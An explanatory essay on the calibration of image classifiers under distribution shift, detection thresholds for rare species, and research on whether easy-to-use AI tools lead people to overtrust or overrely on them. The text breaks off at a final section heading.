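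Calibration error was much larger on drawings. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 0.55 on *ImageNet-Sketch*, a set of drawings of the ImageNet categories, for models trained on photographs. Since a confidence score cannot exceed 1, a model overconfident by that much must be wrong on more than half of the drawings.

Results for vision-language models also depend heavily on the subject. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a model with no extra training for the task. Over ten specialised datasets, it was right 74.3% of the time, with an average calibration error of 0.044. It classified 97.1% of the pet photographs correctly but only 63.8% of the satellite images, where its calibration error was 0.091. On aircraft types it was right only 35.9% of the time, but its calibration error was just 0.066 because its confidence scores were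 appropriately low. Someone who prints only the labels would not see those scores.

### Correcting the scores

A common way to correct over- or underconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant before softmax. Dividing by 2 turns raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the top softmax score from 0.94 to 0.74. A constant below 1 raises the top score instead. The predicted label stays the same in both cases. Someone has to choose the constant using labelled images, and the nine-line program leaves this step out.

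The correction can work very well on images like those used to choose the constant. Hekler and colleagues reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduced a large EVA-02 model's error from 0.262 to 0.030 in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, but they tested only on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

On shifted images, the correction can do harm. Hekler and colleagues found that it raised EVA's calibration error by 0.034 at the highest level of damage. Probably the constant had raised scores that were too low for clean images, and so removed the margin that would have compensated for the drop in accuracy. The results of Ziomek and colleagues show the same problem for the Vision Transformer but not for WideResNet:

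| Model | Correction | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, severely damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (CIFAR-100) | None | 0.063 | 0.288 |
| WideResNet (CIFAR-100) | Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 |
| WideResNet (CIFAR-100) | TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 |
| Vision Transformer (ImageNet) | None | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Vision Transformer (ImageNet) | Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 |
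| Vision Transformer (ImageNet) | TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Ziomek and colleagues propose TrustMix, a method that measures how far the model's internal description of an image lies from those of its training images and makes the prediction more cautious as the distance grows. On ImageNet, predictions tended to be worse at greater distances, but the relationship was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.39). The model's calculations therefore contain some evidence that an image is unusual, which the nine-line program does not use. Even with TrustMix, WideResNet had an average gap of 19 percentage points on damaged images.

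Another option is to average the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared ensembles with temperature scaling for models pretrained on satellite images. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of DOFA-Base by 0.017 under mild shift but raised it by 0.058 under severe shift. For OLMo-Base, it lowered the error slightly at every level of shift. Under severe shift, ensembles lowered the error by 0.007 for DOFA-Base and 0.182 for OLMo-Base.

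Artificial blur and fog only roughly imitate real changes in images, such as those caused by moving a camera from woodland to heath. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore used eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including one with camera-trap photographs from different places, sorted into 182 categories. They trained 420 models, some from scratch and others by fine-tuning large pretrained models (training them further on images for the new task). The fine-tuned models were consistently better calibrated on shifted images than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned models were the best calibrated.

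They also tried adding unrelated photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, when choosing the constant for temperature scaling. This made single models better calibrated under shift, but often worse calibrated on familiar images. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration in both cases.

A pretrained model can be better calibrated than one trained from scratch and still be poorly calibrated. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which adapting CLIP to a new task made it more overconfident. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models on photographs of skin conditions, even the newer ones became less well calibrated as image damage made them less accurate. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the newer models had done well on shifted ImageNet photographs because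 of extensive pretraining on similar images. An ecologist who fine-tunes such a model on a few thousand night photographs may not get the same benefit.

### Thresholds and rare species

Detectors also need a score threshold, and example code often uses one chosen only for demonstration. PyTorch's detector example uses 0.9, while the tutorial uses 0.5 for a related detector. The tutorial calls its value illustrative and says that users should choose their own with labelled data. If the ecologist copies the 0.9, her results will omit a half-hidden deer that scored 0.7, and nothing in them will show that the detector found it.

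A suitable threshold depends partly on how rare the species is. Suppose 1% of her 10,000 photographs contain a wildcat. Her detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of the photographs with a wildcat, and a specificity of 95%, so it does not flag 95% of the others.

- Of the 100 photographs with a wildcat, it flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 without one, it flags 5%, or 495.
- Only 95 of its 590 alarms are right, or 16%.

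The detector classifies 95% of the photographs correctly, but a user who records every alarm as a wildcat will be wrong five times out of six. If wildcats appeared in 20% of the photographs, the same detector would give 1,900 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct.

A higher threshold might reduce the sensitivity to 80% and raise the specificity to 99.5%. In the original collection, the detector would then give 80 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% of its alarms would be right. However, it would miss 20 wildcats instead of 5. The lower threshold may suit her better if she intends to check every alarm herself, but she needs a higher one if she plans to publish a map of the alarms unchecked.

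Rarity also changes what a score means. Suppose the developers tested the detector on photographs, half of which contained a wildcat, and alarms scoring 0.9 were right 90% of the time, or nine times for every one wrong. In the ecologist's forest, photographs without a wildcat outnumber those with one by 99 to 1. If the photographs otherwise look the same, the detector will give nine right alarms at that score for every 99 wrong ones, so only about 8% will be right. A model that was perfectly calibrated in testing can therefore be badly overconfident in use, even if it recognises wildcats as well as before.

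### Different weights under the same name

`DEFAULT` in the program selects the weights that PyTorch describes as the best available, and PyTorch warns that these may change between versions of the library. For ResNet-50, it currently selects the second set, which is right on 80.9% of the ImageNet test photographs, compared with 76.1% for the first. Both sets have the same 1,000 categories and the same number of weights, so the output looks the same whichever one the program loads.

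An ecologist who follows an older tutorial may get the first set, because the older command `pretrained=True` selects it. A colleague who runs the current example will get the second. Both will report that they used ResNet-50, but their labels will differ on some photographs. Their scores may differ too, as they did for MegaDetector, so a threshold chosen for one set may not suit the other. The first set also requires a resize to 256 pixels instead of 232. Replacing `DEFAULT` with the name of a particular set, such as `IMAGENET1K_V2`, prevents the set from changing unexpectedly.

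A model's name is an even poorer guide when several sets of weights share it. TorchVision offers three sets for the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16, with accuracies of 81.1%, 81.9% and 85.3%. Hekler and colleagues took their ViT-B/16 from another library and measured a calibration error of 0.038 on ImageNet, while Ziomek and colleagues measured 0.058 for one of TorchVision's versions. Some of that difference may come from how each study measured the error, but the two versions were also trained differently.

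### A photograph and a plain request

In 2026, the ecologist doesn't need the nine lines of code. She can upload a photograph to a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, and ask "What animal is this?" without choosing weights or preparing the image. But a service may shrink a large photograph before the model receives it, so a small animal can still lose most of its detail.

An open question also removes the fixed list of categories, so the model can answer "deer" or "no animal". If she asks "Is this a badger, a fox or a wild boar?", she brings back a short list that may lack the right answer, though the model can still answer "none of these". Open answers are harder to sort when she has thousands of photographs, because she will have to combine terms such as "stag", "red deer" and "*Cervus elaphus*", which may all refer to the same species.

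Distribution shift remains a problem. Blurred infrared pictures from a heath may be unlike most of the model's training images, and companies seldom publish enough about those images for her to find out.

The answer may come without a confidence score. If she asks for one, the model will usually generate a percentage as text, just as it generates the animal's name. Like a softmax score, that percentage may not be calibrated.

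A request such as "Is there a wildcat in this picture?" still involves a threshold, because the model has to answer yes or no in doubtful cases, but she can't see or directly set that threshold. The same arithmetic applies to rare species, so most of the "yes" answers may still be wrong.

The company may also replace the model behind the service, and she may be unable to return to the old one. Even without an update, the same photograph can get different answers, because these systems often select words partly at random. With fixed weights, as in the program above, ResNet-50 will give the same photograph the same label each time, even if the label is wrong.

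## Why might easy use lead to overtrust?

A short program can print a wrong label without warning. Users who know this can check for wrong labels, but the worry is that users of easy tools won't. *Democratisation of Usable Machine Learning in Computer Vision* (Bond, Koene and colleagues, 2019) raises this worry about image models. It places machine-learning tools on a spectrum from raw code, the least usable, to web interfaces, the most usable. With some web services, the user only has to upload a dataset, and the service chooses and tunes a model automatically. The ecologist's nine-line program is still code, but sending a plain request to a multimodal model takes even less work than using those services did.

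Bond and colleagues distinguish "usable as in doing" from "usable as in understanding". The ecologist can sort 40,000 photographs with a model (doing) without knowing that its list of categories doesn't include deer (understanding). They compare her to a driver, who doesn't need to know how an engine works but does need to know the rules of the road and the hazards. The comparison may understate the problem, because a driver who steers badly usually finds out at once, while wrong labels in a spreadsheet are hard to notice because they look much like right ones.

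They also see benefits, since small companies could use machine learning without hiring a data scientist and schools could teach it. The threats they list include inaccurate or unfair models released by people who don't understand sampling bias, and the spread of automation bias. They write that naive users are generally more prone to automation bias, so easier tools "could cyclically accelerate" it. They don't explain the cycle, but one plausible reading is that people who trust a model check it less, see fewer of its mistakes and so trust it more.

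Bond and colleagues collected no data for their analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, and they cite no study for the claim about naive users. Their prediction could come true in several different ways, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Smooth running as a sign of competence

Suppose the nine lines of code run on the first try and a label appears within a second. The ecologist notices how easy it was and takes that as a sign that the software is good. She then expects the labels to be right more often than she otherwise would, and accepts more of them.

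Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the feeling of ease while taking in information. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* gives the example of people who expect a good mark because an exam felt easy. They are right often enough to keep using the feeling as evidence, although it sometimes misleads them.

There is good evidence that ease affects belief in short statements. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people read true and false statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. They judged the black statements true more often than chance, regardless of whether they were true, and the yellow ones at about chance. Repetition has a similar effect. According to *Is it all about the feeling?*, more than 50 replications have found that people are more likely to believe familiar statements.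 *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) reports that repetition also makes people more confident in their judgements, whether or not the statements are true. Ease can also affect trust in people. *Make It Short and Easy* reports that the complexity of a username influences how trustworthy its owner seems, beyond the effect of the owner's reputation.

All these studies concern how easily people read or recognise something. Applying their results to how easily people run a program is an extrapolation, because an output such as "badger 0.94" is equally easy to read whether the program took a minute or a week to install.

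Models of technology acceptance, which are closer to the ecologist's situation, predict that people who find a tool easy to use will also consider it more useful and be more willing to use it. But the ecologist may find a program useful because it saves her a week, without thinking its labels are any more accurate. Models of trust in automation do include ease of use among the design features that can affect trust. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a more direct route to overreliance, in which users take a smooth interface as a sign that the system needs no oversight.

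Some of the best experimental evidence concerns speed, which is one part of ease. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined working in university admissions or in sales and received predictions from either an algorithm or a colleague, described as coming either "immediately" or "after a long pause". Participants rated an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate than its fast ones, but rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate.

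Efendić and colleagues attribute this to how hard people think the task is. People saw slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms, but they thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so its effort did not make them trust the prediction more. The effects for algorithms were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, and participants in these two studies only read about the delays.

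The effect might reverse for tasks that people think are hard for a machine. Efendić and colleagues gave image recognition as an example of a task that was then hard for algorithms. People who now think it is easy for a machine might prefer fast answers, while those who still think it is hard might prefer slow ones.

People sometimes rate a chatbot's answers more highly when they arrive more slowly. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes a 2026 experiment by Tan and Nov, in which 240 people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to reply. People who got two-second replies rated them as less thoughtful and less useful, and many of those who waited longer took the pause as a sign of "thinking". The delay did not significantly change how often they prompted the chatbot or copied its text. A fast, effortless tool therefore doesn't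 always seem more competent, and people who think better of a tool don't always use it differently.

A delay may also help people judge a system. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, suggest that fast responses may be the wrong goal when an algorithm helps with an important decision, such as whether to consider someone for parole.

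### Answers get cheaper, but checks do not

Ease of use could also lead people to check less without changing what they believe. Suppose the ecologist needs six seconds to decide whether a photograph contains an animal. Labelling all 40,000 by hand would take her about 67 hours. The model can label them overnight, but checking every label would take her just as long as labelling by hand, so she would save no time.

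If she can spare ten hours, she can check 6,000 labels. When setting up a model took weeks, she might have used one only for the 8,000 photographs from a single valley, and she could have checked 75% of the labels. Now she can easily run it on her whole collection of 40,000, and can check only 15%. If one label in ten is wrong, she is accepting about 3,400 wrong labels among the 34,000 she hasn't checked, compared with about 200 before. She overrelies on the model more often, but if she correctly expects that error rate, she doesn't overtrust it.

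*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort and benefit of doing a task themselves or checking the AI's answer against simply accepting that answer. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online, who had to find the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually set to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests.

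The researchers changed the cost of checking in several ways:

- Larger mazes take longer to check. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions on 25 × 25 mazes than on 10 × 10 ones.
- For some people, the software highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. On the largest mazes, 50 × 50, this reduced overreliance. On the smaller ones, it made no clear difference.
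- Other people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to follow. They overrelied more than those who saw the highlighted path.
- In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the mistake obvious. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people.

People also overrelied on the AI less when each maze they got right earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

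These results support the claim that people overrely more when checking takes more effort, but they don't show that getting answers easily has the same effect, because participants in all the studies received the AI's suggestion without effort. Once the ecologist has a label, a purely rational decision about whether to check it would depend on the effort of checking and the likely harm from a mistake, not on how easily she got the label. In this account, ease of use matters mainly because she no longer labels by hand, which required looking at every photograph, and because she gets more labels than she has time to check.

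Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust from influencing the results. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", gave no figure for its accuracy and, after a practice phase, stopped telling participants whether they were right. Their results fit the idea that people's checking can change while their belief in the AI stays the same, but do not prove it, because they did not analyse how trust affected behaviour. The stakes were low, and the highlighted paths were unusually informative. In image classification, highlights typically mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the label, which doesn't show the ecologist whether the label is right.

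### The work that used to reveal mistakes

Before pretrained models were available, the ecologist would have had to train her own. While labelling several thousand photographs, she would have seen the difficult ones, such as those with fog, raindrops on the lens or only a deer's hindquarters in the frame. She would probably also have tested her model on labelled photographs she had set aside, and learned that it did badly at night. With a pretrained model, she can get labels without doing any of this, so nothing corrects her initial expectation of its accuracy.

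An uncorrected expectation could be too low or too high. But *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) cites research in which people initially trusted automation too much, and their trust came to depend on its performance only as they gained experience. If that holds for image models, users who never see the models' mistakes will tend to stay too optimistic.

Looking through training pictures can also reveal bad shortcuts. Shen describes a model that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, because spoons were common in the ImageNet pictures of it. Someone who only downloads the weights never sees the spoons that a person collecting those pictures might have noticed. Bond and colleagues mention black bars at the edges of images, which can accidentally reveal the right answer during training and make a model look better than it is. They also warn that people who depend on machines for long enough may lose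 their own skills. After three years of leaving the night pictures to a model, the ecologist may find it harder to spot its mistakes.

There is little psychological evidence for this explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues added their practice phase, with immediate feedback, because people in pilot tests behaved erratically until they got used to the task and the AI. This suggests that practice with known answers matters, but the main studies did not compare people who had practised with people who had not.

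Hard work could also increase overtrust. Efendić and colleagues describe an experiment by Kruger and colleagues in which people rated a painting more highly when they believed the artist had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4. If people value their own effort in the same way, an ecologist who has spent a month building a classifier may think too highly of it.

### New users with less knowledge

Easier tools may also raise average overtrust by attracting different people. Suppose a classifier has 100 users, all of whom can program and know something about how such models fail, and 10 of them overtrust it. A web version then attracts 900 newcomers, of whom 360 overtrust it. The share of users who overtrust the model rises from 10% to 37%, although none of the original users has changed their mind.

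Bond and colleagues rely most directly on this explanation when they say that naive users are more prone to automation bias. Knowledge plausibly helps. Beginners who used the bird app Merlin, for instance, admitted that they could not recognise its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues list expertise among the influences on how much people rely on AI, but they also point out that skilled professionals overrely on plausible answers, especially when they lack time to check them. Some newcomers may also be more cautious than experts because they know how little they know.

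A higher share of overtrusting users doesn't necessarily mean the web version did more harm than good. Many of the 900 newcomers may have had no way to sort their photographs before.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results in two possible experiments. In the first, researchers give the same model to two randomly chosen groups of ecologists, but one group's version runs immediately and the other's takes an hour to set up. The researchers ask everyone how accurate they expect the model to be and record how many photographs they open. In the second, researchers ask half the participants to label a sample of photographs before using the model.

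| Explanation | Expected accuracy | Checking | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth running looks like competence | Higher with the easy version, even before people see any labels | Less with the easy version, because people see less need for it | Convincing people that the ease comes from the software library, not the model |
| Checking costs too much | The same with both versions | Less when people have more labels than they can check | Cheaper checks or a greater reward for being right |
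| People no longer do the work that reveals mistakes | Further from the truth among people who did not label a sample first | Less effective, because people don't know where to look | Having everyone label a sample |
| Easier tools attract less knowledgeable users | The same with both versions, because the researchers assigned them at random | The same with both versions | Comparing users who have the same knowledge |

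Only a change in how accurate users expect the model to be can distinguish overtrust from overreliance. If the ecologists with the easy version open fewer photographs but expect the same number of mistakes, advising them to trust the model less would not address the cause. If easy tools attract less knowledgeable users, a survey would find more overtrust among users of those tools even though ease had not changed anyone's trust.

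### Cheap tests and correct answers

Easy use could also improve calibration, because it lets people test a model more often. Shen provides the theoretical basis for this view. He argues that people can evaluate their trust in a model if they can run it at will, even if they can't see how it works. Like Jacovi and Miller, he starts from a contract that states what the user trusts the model to do. The user then estimates

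P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen considers free access sufficient because someone who can run the model on any data can collect this evidence directly. He also considers free access necessary for many real problems, because knowing how a complex system works rarely shows how well it will perform. For example, people test a new drug in trials even when they have a good theory of why it should work.

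The nine-line program gives the ecologist this kind of access. If she has already labelled 300 photographs, she can compare three models on them in an afternoon and test each new version as it comes out. If a model labels 246 of the 300 correctly, she can estimate its accuracy at 82%, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 300) ≈ 0.043

The easiest tools don't always allow such tests. Shen says that someone who uses a research model through a web app that limits requests has less access than someone who can run it freely. A plain request to a multimodal model may therefore be easier to write than the nine lines of code but harder to repeat on 300 photographs.

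Shen may be right, and so may Bond and colleagues, because Shen's argument is about what people can find out, while Bond and colleagues worry about what people will do. Shen also admits that an evaluation can take enormous effort, and that the user first needs a clear contract and enough data. Easy software reduces the work of running the model but doesn't produce the correct labels needed for comparison.

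Ease of use can therefore improve calibration only if users see the right answers as well as the model's outputs. Without right answers, the ecologist can run the model on 40,000 photographs and learn how many it labels "empty", but not how many of those labels are wrong. Testing the model's consistency might reveal a few mistakes, but not those it makes every time. If repetition makes labels more believable, as it does statements, she may also come to believe a wrong label more firmly because she keeps seeing it.

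It also matters which photographs she checks. If she looks only at those labelled "animal", she will see the false alarms but none of the missed animals. A model that rarely raises false alarms would then seem excellent to her, even if it missed half the deer.

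## What evidence is there that easy use causes overtrust?

To show that ease of use causes overtrust, researchers would have to give people the same model in an easier and a harder form, then compare people's trust with the model's accuracy. None of the six relevant studies did this. Two found high usability and high trust in the same system. Three asked people how they build, choose or test models, and one mainly assessed how easy a large group of models is to use.

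### Usability and trust in the same system

Care homes have to record what residents at risk of malnutrition eat and drink, and staff usually estimate it afterwards. *Food for thought* (Pfisterer, Boger and Wong, 2019) describes a computer vision system that would do this from pictures of residents' plates by separating the food from the plate, estimating its volume and calculating the nutrients. The researchers showed an early prototype of the interface to advisers such as care workers and dietitians. It scored 89.2 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

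The advisers also rated the prototype and the existing charting system on seven statements from Jian's trust questionnaire. Five of six ratings indicated confidence in the prototype, compared with 2 of 11 for the existing system. None of the six indicated wariness of the prototype, compared with 5 of 10 for the existing system.

Pfisterer and colleagues see a risk of overtrust in these high ratings for an unfinished system. The advisers could not yet check a finished system's results, so their confidence must have come from something else. The easy interface may explain it, but there are other possible explanations. The researchers had deliberately given the prototype a professional look and a clear layout to encourage trust. One adviser expected it to save a lot of time. Several disliked the old system, whose records did not help them decide which residents most needed a dietitian, so almost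 any replacement might have looked good to them.

The samples were also very small. The paper mentions five advisers, but its table contains six ratings of the prototype and up to 11 of the existing system, so a difference between the raters could explain part of the result. The difference in confidence was only just significant (p = 0.042). The same numbers of people agreed with the statement "I can trust the system" (5 of 6 for the prototype and 2 of 11 for the existing system), but that difference was not significant (p = 0.08) because the researchers tested the original seven-point ratings, not the number of people who agreed. They had no accuracy figure for the finished system, so they could not measure whether the advisers trusted it too much.

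Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, studied more people, but their system works with text, not images. The system, CoSLR, uses language models to find research papers, summarise them and write a literature review. The user has to approve the search, choose the papers and validate the final report. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, watched a short video, tried the system for about 15 minutes and filled in a questionnaire.

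Twenty-seven of the 63 rated the system's usability highly. When asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 22 answered 4 or 5 out of 5. Islam and colleagues suggest that quick, fluent, well-structured answers make an assistant pleasant to use and may also make people feel less need to check it.

However, they do not report whether the people who found CoSLR easy to use were the ones who trusted it. The two totals fit very different possibilities:

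| People who gave both high ratings | Share with high trust among the 27 who rated usability highly | Share with high trust among the other 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 61% |
| 9 | 33% | 36% |
| 22 | 81% | 0% |

If nobody gave both ratings, the people who liked the interface least were the most trusting. If nine people gave both, usability and trust were almost unrelated. Only an overlap well above nine would suggest that they go together, and even then a third factor, such as enthusiasm for AI, might explain both.

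Islam and colleagues tested whether people who expected to save more time also trusted the system more, and found a modest correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.017). They do not think this shows that saving time affects trust. The participants had not completed a full review, so they did not know how much time the system would save, and the questionnaire offered no option for saving no time. The researchers think the answers partly reflect people's general attitude to AI.

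The trust ratings are not evidence of overtrust either, because the researchers did not measure how accurate the summaries were or observe whether anyone checked them. Someone who answers 4 out of 5 after a 15-minute trial might still read the sources before publishing a review. High trust was more common among people who did not describe themselves as researchers (43.5%) than among those who did (30%). This fits the idea that easy tools attract less knowledgeable and more trusting users, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

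Islam and colleagues support their argument with an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which making people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced overreliance but also made the interface seem less useful. Because this is an experiment, it is stronger evidence that effort can matter. But the effort went into thinking about the advice, whereas an ecologist can spend an hour installing software without thinking about any of the labels.

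### Accuracy as the only test

In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) studied what people do with tools that make machine learning accessible. They interviewed 14 people who were building models for their own purposes without a degree in machine learning, artificial intelligence, statistics or mathematics. They also interviewed 10 professional consultants, some of whose clients were among the 14, and collected written accounts from another 98 non-experts.

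The non-experts typically found a working example online and adapted it without learning why its author had built it that way. They rarely read the documentation. Nearly half of the survey respondents had tried only one algorithm. Almost all judged success only by the percentage of correct answers, and some started using a model as soon as that figure "looked good". In the interviews, none doubted that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than the consultants did.

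None of them mentioned overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. The ecologist could easily miss it too, because camera traps often take several pictures of the same animal within seconds. Suppose she trains a classifier and tests it on 1,000 photographs that she set aside at random. For 800 of them, the training set contains a nearly identical picture. The model labels 98% of those correctly, but only 70% of the other 200. Her test accuracy is then 92.4% (784 + 140 = 924 correct labels), although she should expect only about 70% on new animals.

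This study provides good evidence that people can build a model, be satisfied with it and overlook serious weaknesses. It provides much weaker evidence that ease of use was the reason. Everyone in the non-expert group used publicly available tools, so the study had no similar group using harder tools for comparison. The consultants were more cautious, but they also had years of training, which may explain the difference.

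The consultants were more careful than the non-experts, even though they strongly preferred graphical tools in which they could drag and drop the parts of a model. Most of the non-experts, many of whom were software engineers, preferred to write or copy code. This is the opposite of what we would expect if easier tools caused overtrust. It doesn't show that graphical tools make people more careful, though, because it is more likely that experience shaped both the consultants' choice of tools and their caution.

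The consultants themselves attributed their clients' trust to how closely the clients had taken part in building the model. They showed clients each new version and kept the models explainable, even when this reduced performance somewhat. The care-home advisers had likewise taken part in a design project that treated future users as collaborators. Involvement could therefore have raised trust in both cases, and it usually takes extra effort.

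Yang and colleagues did not test the participants' models, so they could not measure how far anyone's trust exceeded a model's accuracy. Some of the models may also have been good enough for their purpose. One participant built a detector for household sounds, such as a microwave finishing, that worked well only in his own home, which was the only place he needed it.

Experts can rely on accuracy figures too. For *Mediation Challenges and Socio-Technical Gaps for Explainable Deep Learning Applications*, Brandão, Carbonera and colleagues (2019) interviewed five researchers at an industrial laboratory, four of whom had doctorates. Before the interview, each received a description of an imaginary project to read paper ballots automatically. Voters write their candidates' numbers on these ballots when electronic voting machines fail. The researchers had to sketch a suitable model with Keras,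 a library that makes neural networks easier to build, and could use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

All five used MNIST, although they were free to choose something else. All cited accuracy figures to justify their choice of model or to comment on its quality. One pointed out that a solution with more than 99% accuracy already existed and concluded, "So, I don't have to worry." Another admitted he had skimmed the description for keywords and remembered only "MNIST" and "Keras".

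A figure of 99% is less reassuring for ballots than it sounds. If a candidate's number has five digits and the model reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it reads the whole number correctly with a probability of

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

About one ballot in 20 would then contain a mistake, even if voters' handwriting resembled MNIST. Only one of the five raised the problem of handwriting unprompted. He said that people write digits differently in different regions, so MNIST might not be the best choice.

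The others raised further problems once the interviewers asked about the system's use. One worried that the vote counts could look plausible and still be wrong. Another suggested the system should report its confidence in each number so a person could decide about doubtful ballots. They knew enough to question the model, but the familiar task and impressive published score had not led them to. Knowledge may therefore protect people less than hoped if nothing prompts them to use it.

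The interviews do not show how these researchers would treat a real election. The instructions named Keras and MNIST and required only a basic model, which could be incomplete, so starting from a standard example was reasonable. In a separate survey of 15 experts at the laboratory, 11 mentioned ease of use when discussing their tools, but Brandão and colleagues did not examine whether those who valued it most also trusted their models most.

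### Convenient models that developers still test

Developers also choose pretrained models partly for their convenience. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who use Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models. All 12 preferred models from such a website to code from individual projects, which often takes longer to understand. One called the models on Hugging Face "plug and play".

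Most of them also checked how many people had downloaded a model and took a high number as a sign that others trusted it. Ease of use could therefore affect trust indirectly, because people may download a model for being easy to run and others may then take its popularity as a sign of accuracy. Popularity does not guarantee good documentation either. One language model with 6.9 million downloads a month had no model card, the page that normally describes how a model works and how well it performs.

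However, before settling on a model, the developers typically downloaded a few candidates, trained them further on their own data, tested them and compared the results. Shen says easy access makes this kind of testing possible. Nine of the 12 said that a model's actual performance often differed from what its makers claimed, which they could know only because somebody had tested the models. Two described following the published steps exactly without getting the published results.

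The interviews therefore suggest that people can choose a model for its convenience without trusting its answers. But the interviewees were not typical users. Jiang and colleagues invited the people who had contributed the most models to Hugging Face, and those who took part had contributed between four and about 2,500 each. The interviewees also trained the models further, which required labelled data, and someone with labelled data can easily hold some back for a test. The ecologist who runs a ready-made model on her photographs doesn't need labels to use it, so she would have to label some photographs specifically to test it.

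The study also describes the developers' habits rather than counting their mistakes. The developers may have tested their models more thoroughly in some projects than in others. Jiang and colleagues also did not compare them with developers who had to use less convenient models, so the interviews cannot show whether convenience led to more or less testing.

### Easy access and help with checking

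Many pretrained models are still hard to use. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) assessed 89 large models trained on satellite images and similar data. An ecologist might use one to map forests or detect changes in land use. Two raters examined what the developers had released for each model between October 2025 and January 2026.

| What the developers provided | Models |
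|---|---|
| No trained weights | 26 |
| Weights, with little guidance | 19 |
| Weights and a description of the required software | 18 |
| A complete example that users can run | 20 |
| An online service that users can call from a program | 1 |
| A graphical interface | 5 |

About half the models therefore required users to train them from scratch or work out the setup themselves. Only six offered an online service or a graphical interface. The difficulty of using most of the others is likely to deter people before they get any output they could overtrust.

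The raters also looked for features that help people check a model's output. Of the 63 models with available weights, 61 came with the code and data to reproduce their published test results. Only one had tools to explain its answers, and only two helped users compare the output visually with maps or observations on the ground. None had a documented way to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

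Models that were easier to access usually gave users no more help with checking. Prithvi, from IBM and NASA, and Google's AlphaEarth both had graphical interfaces, but they offered no more checking features than DINO-MM, which came with weights and a minimal description. Access may also be improving faster than support for checking. Of the models released in 2025, 54% came with at least a complete example, compared with 27% of those released in 2024. The raters saw no similar improvement in checking features, though there were too few models each year to be sure of a trend.

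There is slight evidence in the other direction. Tessera and SatLas, both among the six easiest models to use, had tools for visual comparison, and none of the other 57 models with available weights did. A team that builds a good interface may be more likely to include a way to check the results, but two models are not much evidence for this.

These results support one step in the argument, that answers become easier to get but no easier to check. They describe only the software, so they cannot show that Prithvi users trust their model more, or check it less, than DINO-MM users do. The raters also counted only documented features, so an experienced programmer might still be able to estimate uncertainty with some of the models.

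Before the assessment, Young and colleagues surveyed 11 scientists at a conservation monitoring centre, and their answers suggest that experts do check results. Ten said they compared results with detailed images at selected places, nine compared them with field data, nine considered whether the patterns made ecological or geographical sense, and eight used published test results. Of the ten who chose what would matter most for trusting an AI's output in a publication or policy, five chose a clear display of where the model was uncertain and three chose high accuracy on standard tests.

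This looks very different from the non-experts in Yang and colleagues' study, who were usually satisfied with accuracy. Subject knowledge does not explain the difference, since most of those non-experts also knew their subject well. The questions may explain some of it. Young and colleagues asked specifically about validation, which could remind people of every check they had ever used. Yang and colleagues asked survey respondents to describe a project, and some may have left out checks they had done. The scientists also described their general habits, because only a few had worked directly with geospatial foundation models.

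One of the scientists, who had more than ten years' experience, feared that the "sheer ease and rapidity" of moving from data to decisions could lead organisations to bypass checks with experts, data and the people affected. This is an informed prediction, but the survey did not record any case in which it had happened.

### An experiment that could settle the question

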